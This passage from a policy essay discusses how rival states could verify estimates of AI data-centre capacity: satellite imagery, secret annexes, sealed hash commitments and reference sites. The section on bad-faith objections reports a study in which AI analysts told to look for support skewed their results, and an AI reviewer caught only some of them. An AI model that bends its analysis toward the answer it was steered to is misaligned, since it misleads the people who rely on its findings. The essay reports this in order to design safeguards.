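Commercial satellite companies usually restrict who may receive a copy of an image, but the file can identify the image by supplier, date and location so that the rival can buy its own copy. The Federation of American Scientists puts prices at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so images of even a large campus would cost a government very little. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse for counting fans but show when construction started. A supplier might refuse to sell to the rival, so the investigators should choose images that are available from more than one company.

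Estimates that rely on secret sources are harder to audit. The usual answer is to put the secret evidence in an annex that only approved readers may see. Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows the limits of this, because the accused state most needs to see the annex and is least likely to get it. A better approach is to calculate the estimate with and without the secret evidence, and publish the result without it, including the range. If that result supports the accusation, the rival doesn't need the annex. Otherwise, the accusing government may still act on what it knows, but it shouldn't expect to persuade anyone who can't see the evidence.

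A neutral technical body could read both sides' annexes and report whether the calculations were correct. It could also buy images of every declared site on fixed dates and give them to all members, as the nuclear test ban organization does with seismic data. Members would still argue about who appointed its staff. The body would also have to publish disagreements among its experts to avoid another dispute like the one over Douma.

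### Unequal openness

Epoch AI relies heavily on the permits that American local governments post online. If China publishes less, Chinese analysts can estimate American sites more accurately than Americans can estimate Chinese ones, and the United States may object to also sharing its methods.

Openness also affects which sites analysts find. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Calculating a world total from the database would therefore mean multiplying the known capacity by between 1.3 and 3.3, and a perfect audit of all 96 sites would not narrow that range. Investigators who estimate a national total therefore have to state in the audit file what share of the country's capacity they think they have found and how they estimated that share.

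The fairest remedy is for both states to declare the same few facts about every site above a certain size, such as its location, IT power and type of chip. ChinaTalk proposes a more one-sided rule that would require cloud companies to identify their customers, so that the US government could see how much capacity Chinese companies rent. That would help with the most uncertain part of ChinaTalk's estimate, which could be from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, but it would help Chinese auditors only if Washington shared the results.

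### Objections in bad faith

A rival may look for any analysis that supports the answer it wants, and AI has made this easy. Bertran and colleagues had AI models from 2025 run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Each AI analyst received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and some were also told to look for support. Those with the strongest instructions to do so were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to find the hypothesis supported than those told that it was implausible.

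A second AI system checked every analysis for errors. It rejected more than half of those from analysts told to look for support, compared with a little over a fifth of the others. But the instructions still influenced the results that passed. A reviewer who examines one analysis at a time will therefore catch some manipulation, but can't tell whether an acceptable analysis was the only one run or the most convenient of 500.

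Bertran and colleagues want researchers to report the whole range of results and disclose the prompts. Two governments could adopt the same rule, although neither could be sure that the other had disclosed everything. A rule about the form of an objection would be easier to enforce. Whoever disputes an estimate would have to name the step they dispute, give another value, cite evidence for it and show how the total changes. Calling the estimate unscientific would not be enough. A government could instead claim that the racks at Horinger are 40% full and cite electricity records, which China is in a much better position than Epoch AI to produce.

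This won't persuade a government that has already decided to reject the finding, but other governments will also be reading and can see whether the objection comes with evidence.

### Sealed estimates and reference sites

Each side may suspect the other of adjusting its estimate after seeing the answer. To prevent this, each team puts its estimate in a file with a long random string and publishes only the file's hash. When the team later releases the file, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. Without the random string, a computer could hash every plausible estimate in seconds and find the one that matched. Each team should also register only one hash per site, because otherwise it could publish hashes of five estimates and release only the best one.

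A hash proves when someone made an estimate but not whether it was right. To check accuracy, the two states need sites where the answer is known. Each could open a few data centers to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the yields of selected nuclear tests. Both sides would first estimate each site's power from satellite images and seal the results. Then the owner would disclose the true figure and let visitors check the equipment.

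A handful of sites would be enough to reveal whether the cooling model is generally too high or too low in China. With the error that Epoch AI expects for IT power, n sites would establish the average bias to within this factor, 90% of the time:

e^(1.645 × 0.263 ÷ √n)

The factor is 1.54 with one site, 1.21 with five and 1.15 with ten. Five sites would therefore be enough to show that a model overstated Chinese sites by 50%, and ten would add little more.

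The owner might offer unusually efficient or half-empty buildings as reference sites, so the other side should choose them from a full list. Inspecting reference sites also can't establish how full the racks are at other sites, including Horinger.

Rival governments have not yet tried any of these measures for AI. But the Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as a layer of verification, and private researchers have tested them on real data centers. Sealed estimates would be the easiest of the other measures to try next, because Epoch AI and a Chinese institute could each seal an estimate for the same ten unfinished sites without either government having to disclose anything.
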